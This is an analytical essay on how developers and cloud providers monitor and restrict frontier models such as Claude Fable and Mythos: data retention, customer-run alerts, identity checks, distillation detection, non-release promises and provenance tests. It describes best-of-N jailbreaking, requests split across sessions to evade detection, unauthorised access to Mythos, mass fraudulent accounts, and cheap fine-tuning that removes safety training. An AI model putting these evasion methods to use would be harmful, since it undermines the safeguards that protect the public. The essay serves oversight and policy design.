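Before Fable, the three cloud companies monitored their own platforms for abuse on different terms. In 2025 Microsoft could store prompts and answers from OpenAI's models on Azure for up to 30 days, and its staff could review what the automated systems flagged. Approved customers could have the storage and human review turned off. OpenAI did not see the prompts. Amazon said that Bedrock stored no prompts or answers, that its abuse detection was fully automated, and that developers could not read customers' requests. Google ran automated checks, could log prompts that looked suspicious, and let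 customers apply for an exemption. On all three platforms, the developer depended on the cloud company to notice misuse of its model.

### The 30-day rule

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. Before the launch, many business customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic discarded their prompts once Claude had answered. They could keep those terms for older models, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* required every Fable prompt and answer to be kept for at least 30 days, wherever a customer used the model.

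Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. In the earlier example, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts against a filter with a 0.1% failure rate had a 63% chance of success. If the operator notices the pattern and suspends the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%.

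An operator does not need the full text to stop this attack, because it could count the blocked requests. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero retention, according to its privacy pages. The text matters more when each request looks harmless. An attacker might ask for a network scanner in one session, a script that tests passwords in another, and help with compressing large files in a third. A system administrator could want any of these. Pogorelec describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

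By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as when the automated systems flag it, and each access is logged in a record the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Some customers can get audit logs of access to their data, which let them check part of what Anthropic says about access.

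The retention rule was easy to verify because the software enforced it. Anthropic's API rejected requests to Fable 5 from any customer whose retention setting was off. On Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the customer had to turn on retention in the cloud account, and the data stayed with the cloud company. *Claude Fable 5 Data Retention* (2026), a guide by the software company Lushbinary, says that Bedrock enforced the rule through a setting called "provider_data_sharing". Amazon could check this setting for every customer without reading any prompts.

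### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Banks, hospitals and law firms often could not accept the rule. Some have internal requirements for storing and auditing sensitive data, and some must notify their own clients and amend contracts whenever a new company holds that data. Others handle privileged legal papers or unpublished financial information that only certain people may read. An Anthropic reviewer who opened a flagged conversation might see such information, such as plans for a merger, before it became public.

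On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced a replacement, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it works:

1. The customer's prompts and answers go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, which can be under its own encryption keys.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, or stolen login details.
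3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they send an alert to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff decide whether the alert is real and what to do about it.

Customers choose the outside storage, the keys and the fully automated review separately. Alerts come as a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can load into its usual monitoring software. According to Pogorelec, the case contains no prompts or answers, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the stored conversations.

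Anthropic opened the scheme as a public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Only eligible organisations can join, and everyone else who uses Fable 5.2, the current version, remains under the 30-day rule. The September plan included Microsoft Foundry, but it was still "coming soon" when the beta opened.

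In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. For nearly three months, some customers' conversations were therefore kept in neither the old record nor the new one, although Anthropic had called such records necessary to detect the most sophisticated misuse. Anthropic may have judged that large regulated companies were unlikely to attack anyone. That is reasonable for the companies themselves, but it applies less to a thief who has stolen an employee's login.

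OpenAI made a similar offer in August, as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported. Evidently, important customers would not let either developer keep a month of conversations.

### What the new scheme makes harder to check

Whoever runs the endpoint can still measure whether the automated monitoring is on, but it is harder to check what happens to an alert. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers could read a flagged conversation and judge whether someone was planning an attack. Under the new scheme, they depend on the customer's account of what its staff found, so the evidence is now declared rather than measured, in the terms used here.

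The customer may often be better than an outsider at judging whether an activity is misuse. If a bank's security team has Claude write an attack on the bank's own network, the bank knows that it scheduled the test, but an outsider sees only the attack. The bank also has a strong reason to act on alerts about a stolen password or an AI agent breaking into its databases.

The scheme fails if the customer is the attacker. A front company that received a Safety Case would learn that monitoring had flagged it, and could open an account elsewhere. The scheme therefore depends on choosing carefully who may join. A provider could reduce the risk by sending copies of the most serious alerts to an independent reviewer, but many of the customers who asked for the scheme would object.

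The stored record also depends on the customer, who can keep the data under its own retention policies, according to The Stack. If a customer deleted its records after a week, the automated systems could not connect the first and last steps of a month-long attack. The operator can detect missing records by trying to read them, but it might not detect altered ones. It could keep a hash of every record, as in Shavit's scheme for training runs. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 10 million requests would take up 320 megabytes and reveal almost nothing about the conversations. If a serious incident later came to light, an investigator could use the hashes to check that the customer had handed over the original records.

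Attacks that involve several customers may also be harder to detect. Anthropic wrote in September that effective detection requires comparing data across time and accounts. If each customer's records are stored separately under a separate key, the monitoring systems would have to pass some information between those stores to detect the same attacker using more than one customer's account.

The new scheme improves privacy, but less than "zero data retention" suggests. Outsiders no longer hold or read the conversations, and a theft from Anthropic would not expose them. But the customer still has a copy, which a hacker or a court order could reach. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) made this distinction before the official announcement. According to its documentation, Anthropic may also keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even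 for customers with a zero retention agreement. Customers should ask how that clause applies to the new scheme, since Anthropic has promised that its staff cannot read the data.

Storage costs are unlikely to deter anyone. A bank that sends 10 million requests a month, at 20 kilobytes each, would have to store 200 gigabytes. At 2.3 cents per gigabyte, that would cost about $5 a month, plus charges for reading and writing. Losing features may matter more. Customers on the scheme cannot submit new batch jobs through Anthropic's API or use its service for running long-lived agents, because both need Anthropic to store data.

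A cloud company that made monitoring a condition of service could accept this arrangement if the customer also reported the outcome of every Safety Case within a week and an auditor examined a random sample of cases. The auditor would need to read the underlying conversations, because without the prompts and answers it could not judge whether the staff were right to dismiss a case. The auditor could read them at the customer's offices so that the data stayed on site.

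### Checking who the users are

Monitoring can link suspicious requests to an account, but an account may be only an email address and a payment card. Anthropic has begun to require some users to show a government-issued document, such as a passport or driving licence. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that this applies to "a few use cases" and that an outside company, Persona Identities, carries out the checks. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that Anthropic had not specified the use cases. A list of them would help attackers, but without it a cloud company cannot tell whether the checks cover the riskiest requests.

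For hacking skills, the developers also ask who the user works for and why they want access. Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 for professionals who look for security flaws or test defences with the owner's consent. Organisations that pass this or a similar programme can use the strongest model with fewer restrictions. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic reserves it for these organisations (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fable 5.2 billiger, Claude Data kommt ungefragt*).

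OpenAI opened a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity online, and companies can apply for a whole team. Members must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid stealing data and unauthorised testing. When OpenAI expanded the programme in April, it warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero retention, especially on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request. With those limits, verified users would give up some privacy to use a more capable tool.

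A passport does not show how someone will use Claude. Even a genuine security tester might use it against a company that never agreed to a test. The tester's contract would be better evidence, since it normally lists the systems the client wants tested. If the developer had that list, its software could compare it with the addresses Claude was asked to attack. An unlisted address would be a good reason to pause the work and ask about it.

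Many people use Claude through another company's app, so Anthropic may have no contact with them. In *API safeguards tools*, Anthropic invites app makers to send an identifier for each user, preferably hashed, but does not require them to. A hashed identifier lets Anthropic see that the same person made 40 suspicious requests without learning who that person is. If the app maker sends no identifiers, Anthropic may have to choose between suspending the whole app and taking no action against that person.

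A newer feature lets an app maker register its customers. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes records with fields such as country, account status and a hashed email address. The app maker fills in these details, and Anthropic does not verify them. The app maker can also send the customer a link to Anthropic's Verification Portal. The profile then records whether Anthropic has approved the customer for a given purpose, which is much stronger evidence than the details the app maker enters. A separate type of profile covers companies to which a platform resells Claude.

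A cloud company could require such profiles for any app that uses a model's high-risk abilities, and approval through the portal above some level of use. Requiring passports from everyone, including people with harmless requests, would create a huge store of documents and catch few attackers. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* criticised Fable in June for lacking identity checks, and quoted an executive who wanted AI companies to build them in. The executive also wanted tight limits on what an agent is authorised to do, which would help even when the person behind it has valid identity documents.

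### The distillation campaigns

The largest known test of identity checks has come from competitors that train their models on a stronger model's answers. Developers commonly use this technique, called distillation, on their own models. It is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build a competitor.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models.

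Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought access from proxy services, which resell it. These services ran large networks of accounts and spread their requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. One managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

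A usage limit on each account would not have helped much. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A passport check would have made the campaigns slower and more expensive but might not have stopped them. If a verified account cost $100 on the black market, 24,000 would cost $2.4 million, a modest sum for a company training a frontier model. A reseller that is a real business could also pass the check honestly and then sell access.

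Anthropic says it identified the campaigns from how the accounts behaved, by comparing IP addresses and technical details of the requests. In DeepSeek's case, it found accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A cloud company that runs an endpoint has the same kinds of records for its own platform, but it would see only part of a campaign spread over several platforms, so the operators need to exchange warnings. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing an IP address that a fraudster has used should be safer under antitrust law than agreeing on which customers to refuse.

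Three US security agencies later made similar accusations. On 8 September 2026, they accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). This is a fair point about the technique, but it does not address the allegations about false accounts.

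The evidence that someone made these requests is fairly strong, because Anthropic has the logs. It is harder for an outsider to judge whether the companies Anthropic accuses were responsible, because Anthropic holds the logs and competes with those companies. How much the Chinese developers gained is disputed. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

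Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may do little against distillation. The signals Anthropic listed in September include cyber and biological weapons and stolen credentials, but not distillation, though the list was not complete. If an eligible customer secretly resold access, any alert would go to the reseller. Anthropic says it is working to support other companies' products that serve eligible customers. It should require those companies to name the customers behind the requests and let an auditor check a sample.

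### What a landlord could require

When Anthropic serves Claude from machines rented from SpaceX, SpaceX sees none of these users. Its customer is Anthropic, which holds the accounts, payment details and identity documents. SpaceX can measure how much data enters and leaves the building, but traffic from 24,000 fraudulent accounts would look like any other traffic. It also could not reliably count users by network address, because requests may arrive through Anthropic's servers and carry only those servers' addresses.

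Each quarter, the developer could report to the compute provider how many accounts had access to high-risk abilities, how many of those had passed an identity check, how many it had suspended, and how long it took to respond to serious alerts. These figures would be the developer's own claims, so an auditor would have to compare them with the underlying records. The provider should not ask for the list of users, because that would give it a great deal of private information and, in SpaceX's case, a competitor's customer list.

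The auditor could draw 300 of the high-risk accounts at random and look for records of each account's document check, stated purpose and approval. If all 300 had complete records, the share of all high-risk accounts with missing records would probably be below 1%. The auditor should also examine the largest resellers separately, because a random sample of accounts would probably miss any single reseller, even one that carried a tenth of the traffic.

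The developer might leave an unmonitored client out of its reports. An auditor could look for one by comparing the developer's bills with its monitoring records, because a paying client normally appears in the accounts that the developer's accountants examine. If the developer billed for 100 billion tokens in a month and its monitoring covered 97 billion, the auditor would ask about the other 3 billion. Some might belong to customers with an approved exemption, and some might be errors. The bills would not include a client that paid nothing, such as a partner testing the model or another part of the same company, so the auditor would also need a list of free accounts.

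A compute provider could also require the developer to promptly report confirmed cases of serious misuse, without naming the user. SpaceX could then ask the auditor to check whether Anthropic had fixed the problem. SpaceX would still depend on Anthropic to detect and report the misuse.

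## Promises not to release a model: Claude Mythos Preview

Filters, logs and identity checks work only while people must go through a model's operator to use it. Publishing the weights removes these safeguards, and widening access puts more strain on them. A non-release commitment can rule out either. A cloud company that hosts the model holds some of the accounts, so it can check much of a promise to limit access to a named group, but it has almost no way to check a promise not to publish the weights.

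### Who could use Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations. They could reach the model through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also launch partners, so they used the model as well as hosting it.

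Anthropic wrote, in a passage that the software vendor WaveSpeed quotes, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". In the same sentence, it said that it eventually wanted its users to deploy models of this class at scale. Anthropic was only stating its plans for one model, which left it free to sell a similar one.

The limit was easy to enforce on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the model was available only in the Northern Virginia region and only to organisations on an allow-list. Amazon could therefore have checked which of its customers' accounts could use Mythos on 7 April. It had no such records for the other three routes, and it could not tell who was using an approved account.

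That second gap mattered at once. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access went further.

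A cloud provider hosting the model might have noticed nothing wrong, since a contractor's login looks the same whoever uses it. If the group used Anthropic's own API, the cloud providers would have had no record of the access.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. If 5,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing it in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be about 39%. With 20,000 people, it would be 86%. A condition that limits a model to a named group should therefore limit the number of people as well as organisations, and tie each login to a registered device.

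### How the limit changed in June

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet the company's security requirements first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them. A cloud company could still count the Mythos accounts on its own platform, but without the full list it could not have told whether Anthropic was giving access only to organisations in the group. Anthropic could also enlarge the group whenever it liked, so there was little in its promise to breach.

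The list included SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company. The White House told Anthropic to cut it off over alleged ties to China, according to a WIRED report summarised in The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. Anthropic complied at once, and SK Telecom denied the ties. A host's records could have confirmed that SK Telecom was an approved customer, but not whether Anthropic should have approved it.

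Anthropic also wrote in its 2 June announcement that releasing such abilities to everyone would require safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". A week later, it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and called the new safeguards robust enough. These statements are hard to reconcile, though Anthropic may have been finishing its tests in between. In over 1,000 hours, an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the filters across a wide range of requests). The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

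Anthropic did what it had said in April and kept Mythos Preview off general sale. But Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview. Membership of the group had previously determined whether a customer could use a model of this class at all, and now it determined which filters the customer faced. Amazon could still check which Bedrock accounts could use Mythos 5, but somebody had to attack Fable 5's filters to find out whether the public could get the same abilities from it.

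Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 and found prompts that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, their report led to the export control order of 12 June. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same things, and it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Whoever was right about the danger, testing the model let a compute provider find a gap in a developer's safeguards that it could not have found in its account records.

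The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). An operator can enforce a limit on short notice only if its records already contain the information that defines the limit, and those records list accounts but usually not passports.

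Admission to the group is now by application. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply for vetting. A contract signed now would work better if it set the admission criteria instead of listing names, and required an auditor to check a sample of admissions.

### Why the promise about weights is harder to check

An inspection can only establish what a developer has done so far, so it can't verify that the developer will keep a promise not to publish a model's weights. Even if an auditor searched every site where people share models, the developer could upload the weights later that day.

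Nobody can list all the copies of a model. A trillion-parameter model can fit on a portable drive, and a cloud company's records cover at most the copies on its own machines. Someone with a single copy elsewhere could release the model. Once strangers have downloaded it, the developer can remove its own download page but can't delete their copies.

Someone other than the developer may publish a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. A non-release condition should therefore specify whether it covers theft and leaks by recipients as well as deliberate publication by the developer.

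### Recognising a published model

If a file of weights appears online under an unfamiliar name, an auditor can compare its hash with one recorded during training. An exact copy will match, but a copy that has been fine-tuned or compressed won't, so the auditor then needs to test whether the weights resemble the original model's.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) designed one in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The units inside a layer of a neural network can change places without affecting the model's answers, as long as their connections move with them. Two models trained separately therefore have no reason to have similar units in the same positions, whereas a fine-tuned copy inherits its parent's order. The tester measures how well two models line up, shuffles the units of one of them many times, and measures again after each shuffle:

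p = (1 + number of shuffles that line up at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 9,999 shuffles does as well as the real order, p is 1 in 10,000, meaning that two unrelated models would match this well by chance at most once in 10,000 tests. Zhu and colleagues used tests of this kind to correctly identify every related pair among 210 pairs of open models.

Someone hiding a model's origin can shuffle the units too. The researchers therefore built a second test that works out which units correspond before comparing them. It could trace parts of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B, the larger model Meta had cut down to make it. This test's false alarm rate is based on experiments and lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee.

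If a company offers a suspect model only through an API, the auditor has to compare its answers with those of the model it may derive from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) did this for over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The method found 80–90% of derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived. This accuracy is enough to start an inquiry but not to collect a large penalty.

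The training record could provide stronger evidence. Models retain text from late in training better than earlier text, so a derived model carries a faint trace of the order of its parent's training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) tested for this trace in more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. In all but six cases, the chance of an equally strong match with an unrelated model was about one in 100 million or less. A developer that had committed to its data order before training, as some of the inspection schemes require, could hardly dispute such a result.

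All these tests check whether a model's weights derive from the original weights. A distilled model starts from its own random weights, so comparing its weights with the original's should show no relationship.

A developer can also watermark each copy of a model it shares. When a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had released a watermarked copy. Watermarks help identify who broke a promise, but only after the weights are public.

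### Weights that need approved hardware

To prevent a release, the developer must be unable to make a readable copy alone. Attested machines could in principle achieve this:

1. The developer trains the model inside protected machines, which encrypt the weights before saving them anywhere else.
2. The developer and an independent auditor each hold part of the key, and neither part works without the other.
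3. The machines receive the complete key only after they attest that they are running approved software.
4. The approved software lets staff train, test and serve the model but has no function for exporting readable weights.

The protection must begin at the first training step, before the developer can keep an unencrypted copy. This is the main practical obstacle, because a frontier training run needs far more chips than the eight in a protected Blackwell group. Researchers who study a model's internal workings would need the auditor to approve their tools. If either party lost its part of the key, nobody could decrypt a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a third party should hold a spare.

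Even then, the developer would still have the data and the code. It could train the model again elsewhere, at the full price.

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) suggest a cheaper kind of lock in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*. They adjust a model so that it depends on quirks of a particular chip, such as how many cycles an arithmetic operation takes, or so that it is hard to compress for smaller machines. They say this makes unauthorised use inconvenient, though a well-funded thief could put up with that.

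### Deposits and penalties

Money can discourage a release without any special hardware. A penalty should deter a developer that cares only about profit if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the release

If a developer publishes weights under its own name, the chance of detection is close to 100%. If it quietly gives them to a partner, the chance might be 10%, so the penalty would have to be ten times the gain to deter this.

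The provider could hold a deposit so that it doesn't have to sue. One month's rent from Anthropic to SpaceX will be about $3.1 billion. At 5% interest, tying up that sum would cost Anthropic $155 million a year. A start-up could not afford a deposit as large relative to its size, so large deposits would favour established companies.

American contract law also limits the penalty for breaking such a promise. Courts enforce an agreed payment for breach if it is a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, but not if it merely punishes. Most of the harm from a dangerous open model would fall on people outside the contract, so a cloud company would struggle to show that it expected to lose billions. A discount that the developer earns for each year it keeps the weights private may be easier to enforce, because the provider would be paying for a benefit rather than imposing a penalty.

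A developer can easily comply with a duty to give notice. If the developer must announce any release 60 days ahead, the provider has time to ask for tests or go to court. The duty would not protect against a leak.

A company like Anthropic gives up almost nothing by promising to keep a model's weights private, because it depends on selling access to its models and publishing the weights would destroy much of its income. The promise matters more from a developer that gains users or influence by giving models away, but such a developer is less likely to make it.

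### How long such promises last

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but it published the model that November. OpenAI had described the delay as an experiment and released smaller versions in the meantime, so publishing the full model was more a change of judgement than a broken promise. A cloud company that relied on the February announcement would still have been protected for only nine months.

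In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a firmer commitment from its safety policy, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" are among those who have criticised the decision.

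Anthropic's argument has some merit, and it also applies to non-release. Once a competitor publishes an equally capable model, withholding one's own protects almost nobody. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. But a promise not to release a model is very weak if the developer can decide for itself when competitors have caught up.

A developer can change its policy at any time, but it needs the provider's consent to change a contract. The contract could run for a fixed period, say a year, and let an auditor end the restriction early if equally capable weights are already public. It should also bind any company that buys the developer or its models.

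A law could go further than a provider's conditions, since a developer cannot escape it by changing provider. Microsoft wants legislation that would allow governments to set deployment conditions for the most dangerous capabilities and, if necessary, restrict access to computing power. Publication would still be irreversible, but the developer would risk losing access to computing power from every provider at once.

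### What a ban on open weights would cost

For most models, the case for letting developers publish the weights is strong. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers can examine the weights directly, and small companies can build products without a large developer's permission. Nobody can withdraw the model from users who have downloaded it. When Fable 5 was taken offline on 12 June, customers lost access within hours, but anyone running downloaded weights would have been unaffected. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor them.

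The drawback is that safeguards trained into an open model are easy to remove. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat models on one GPU for less than $200. Afterwards, the largest model refused about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities. The developer of an open model cannot respond as Anthropic did to Amazon's report, because it cannot add a filter to copies that other people run.

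A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, though they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. The same approach looks less promising for hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software, which most customers are paying for.

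The risk of a release also depends on what people can already download. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a successor to the open model Kimi K2, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's test. Keeping weights private does little good if people can already do the same harm with an open model, and the public would still lose the benefits of another open model.

A provider could therefore require a test before publication instead of banning publication outright. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, describes a test OpenAI ran in 2025 on its open model gpt-oss. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below the company's "High" risk level, and added little to what other open models could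 do. OpenAI then published the weights.

A compute provider could require an outside tester to repeat this exercise for any model above an agreed level of ability, and forbid publication only if the altered model was much more capable than those already available. The tester should leave a generous margin for error, because attackers who download the weights can keep trying new methods for years.
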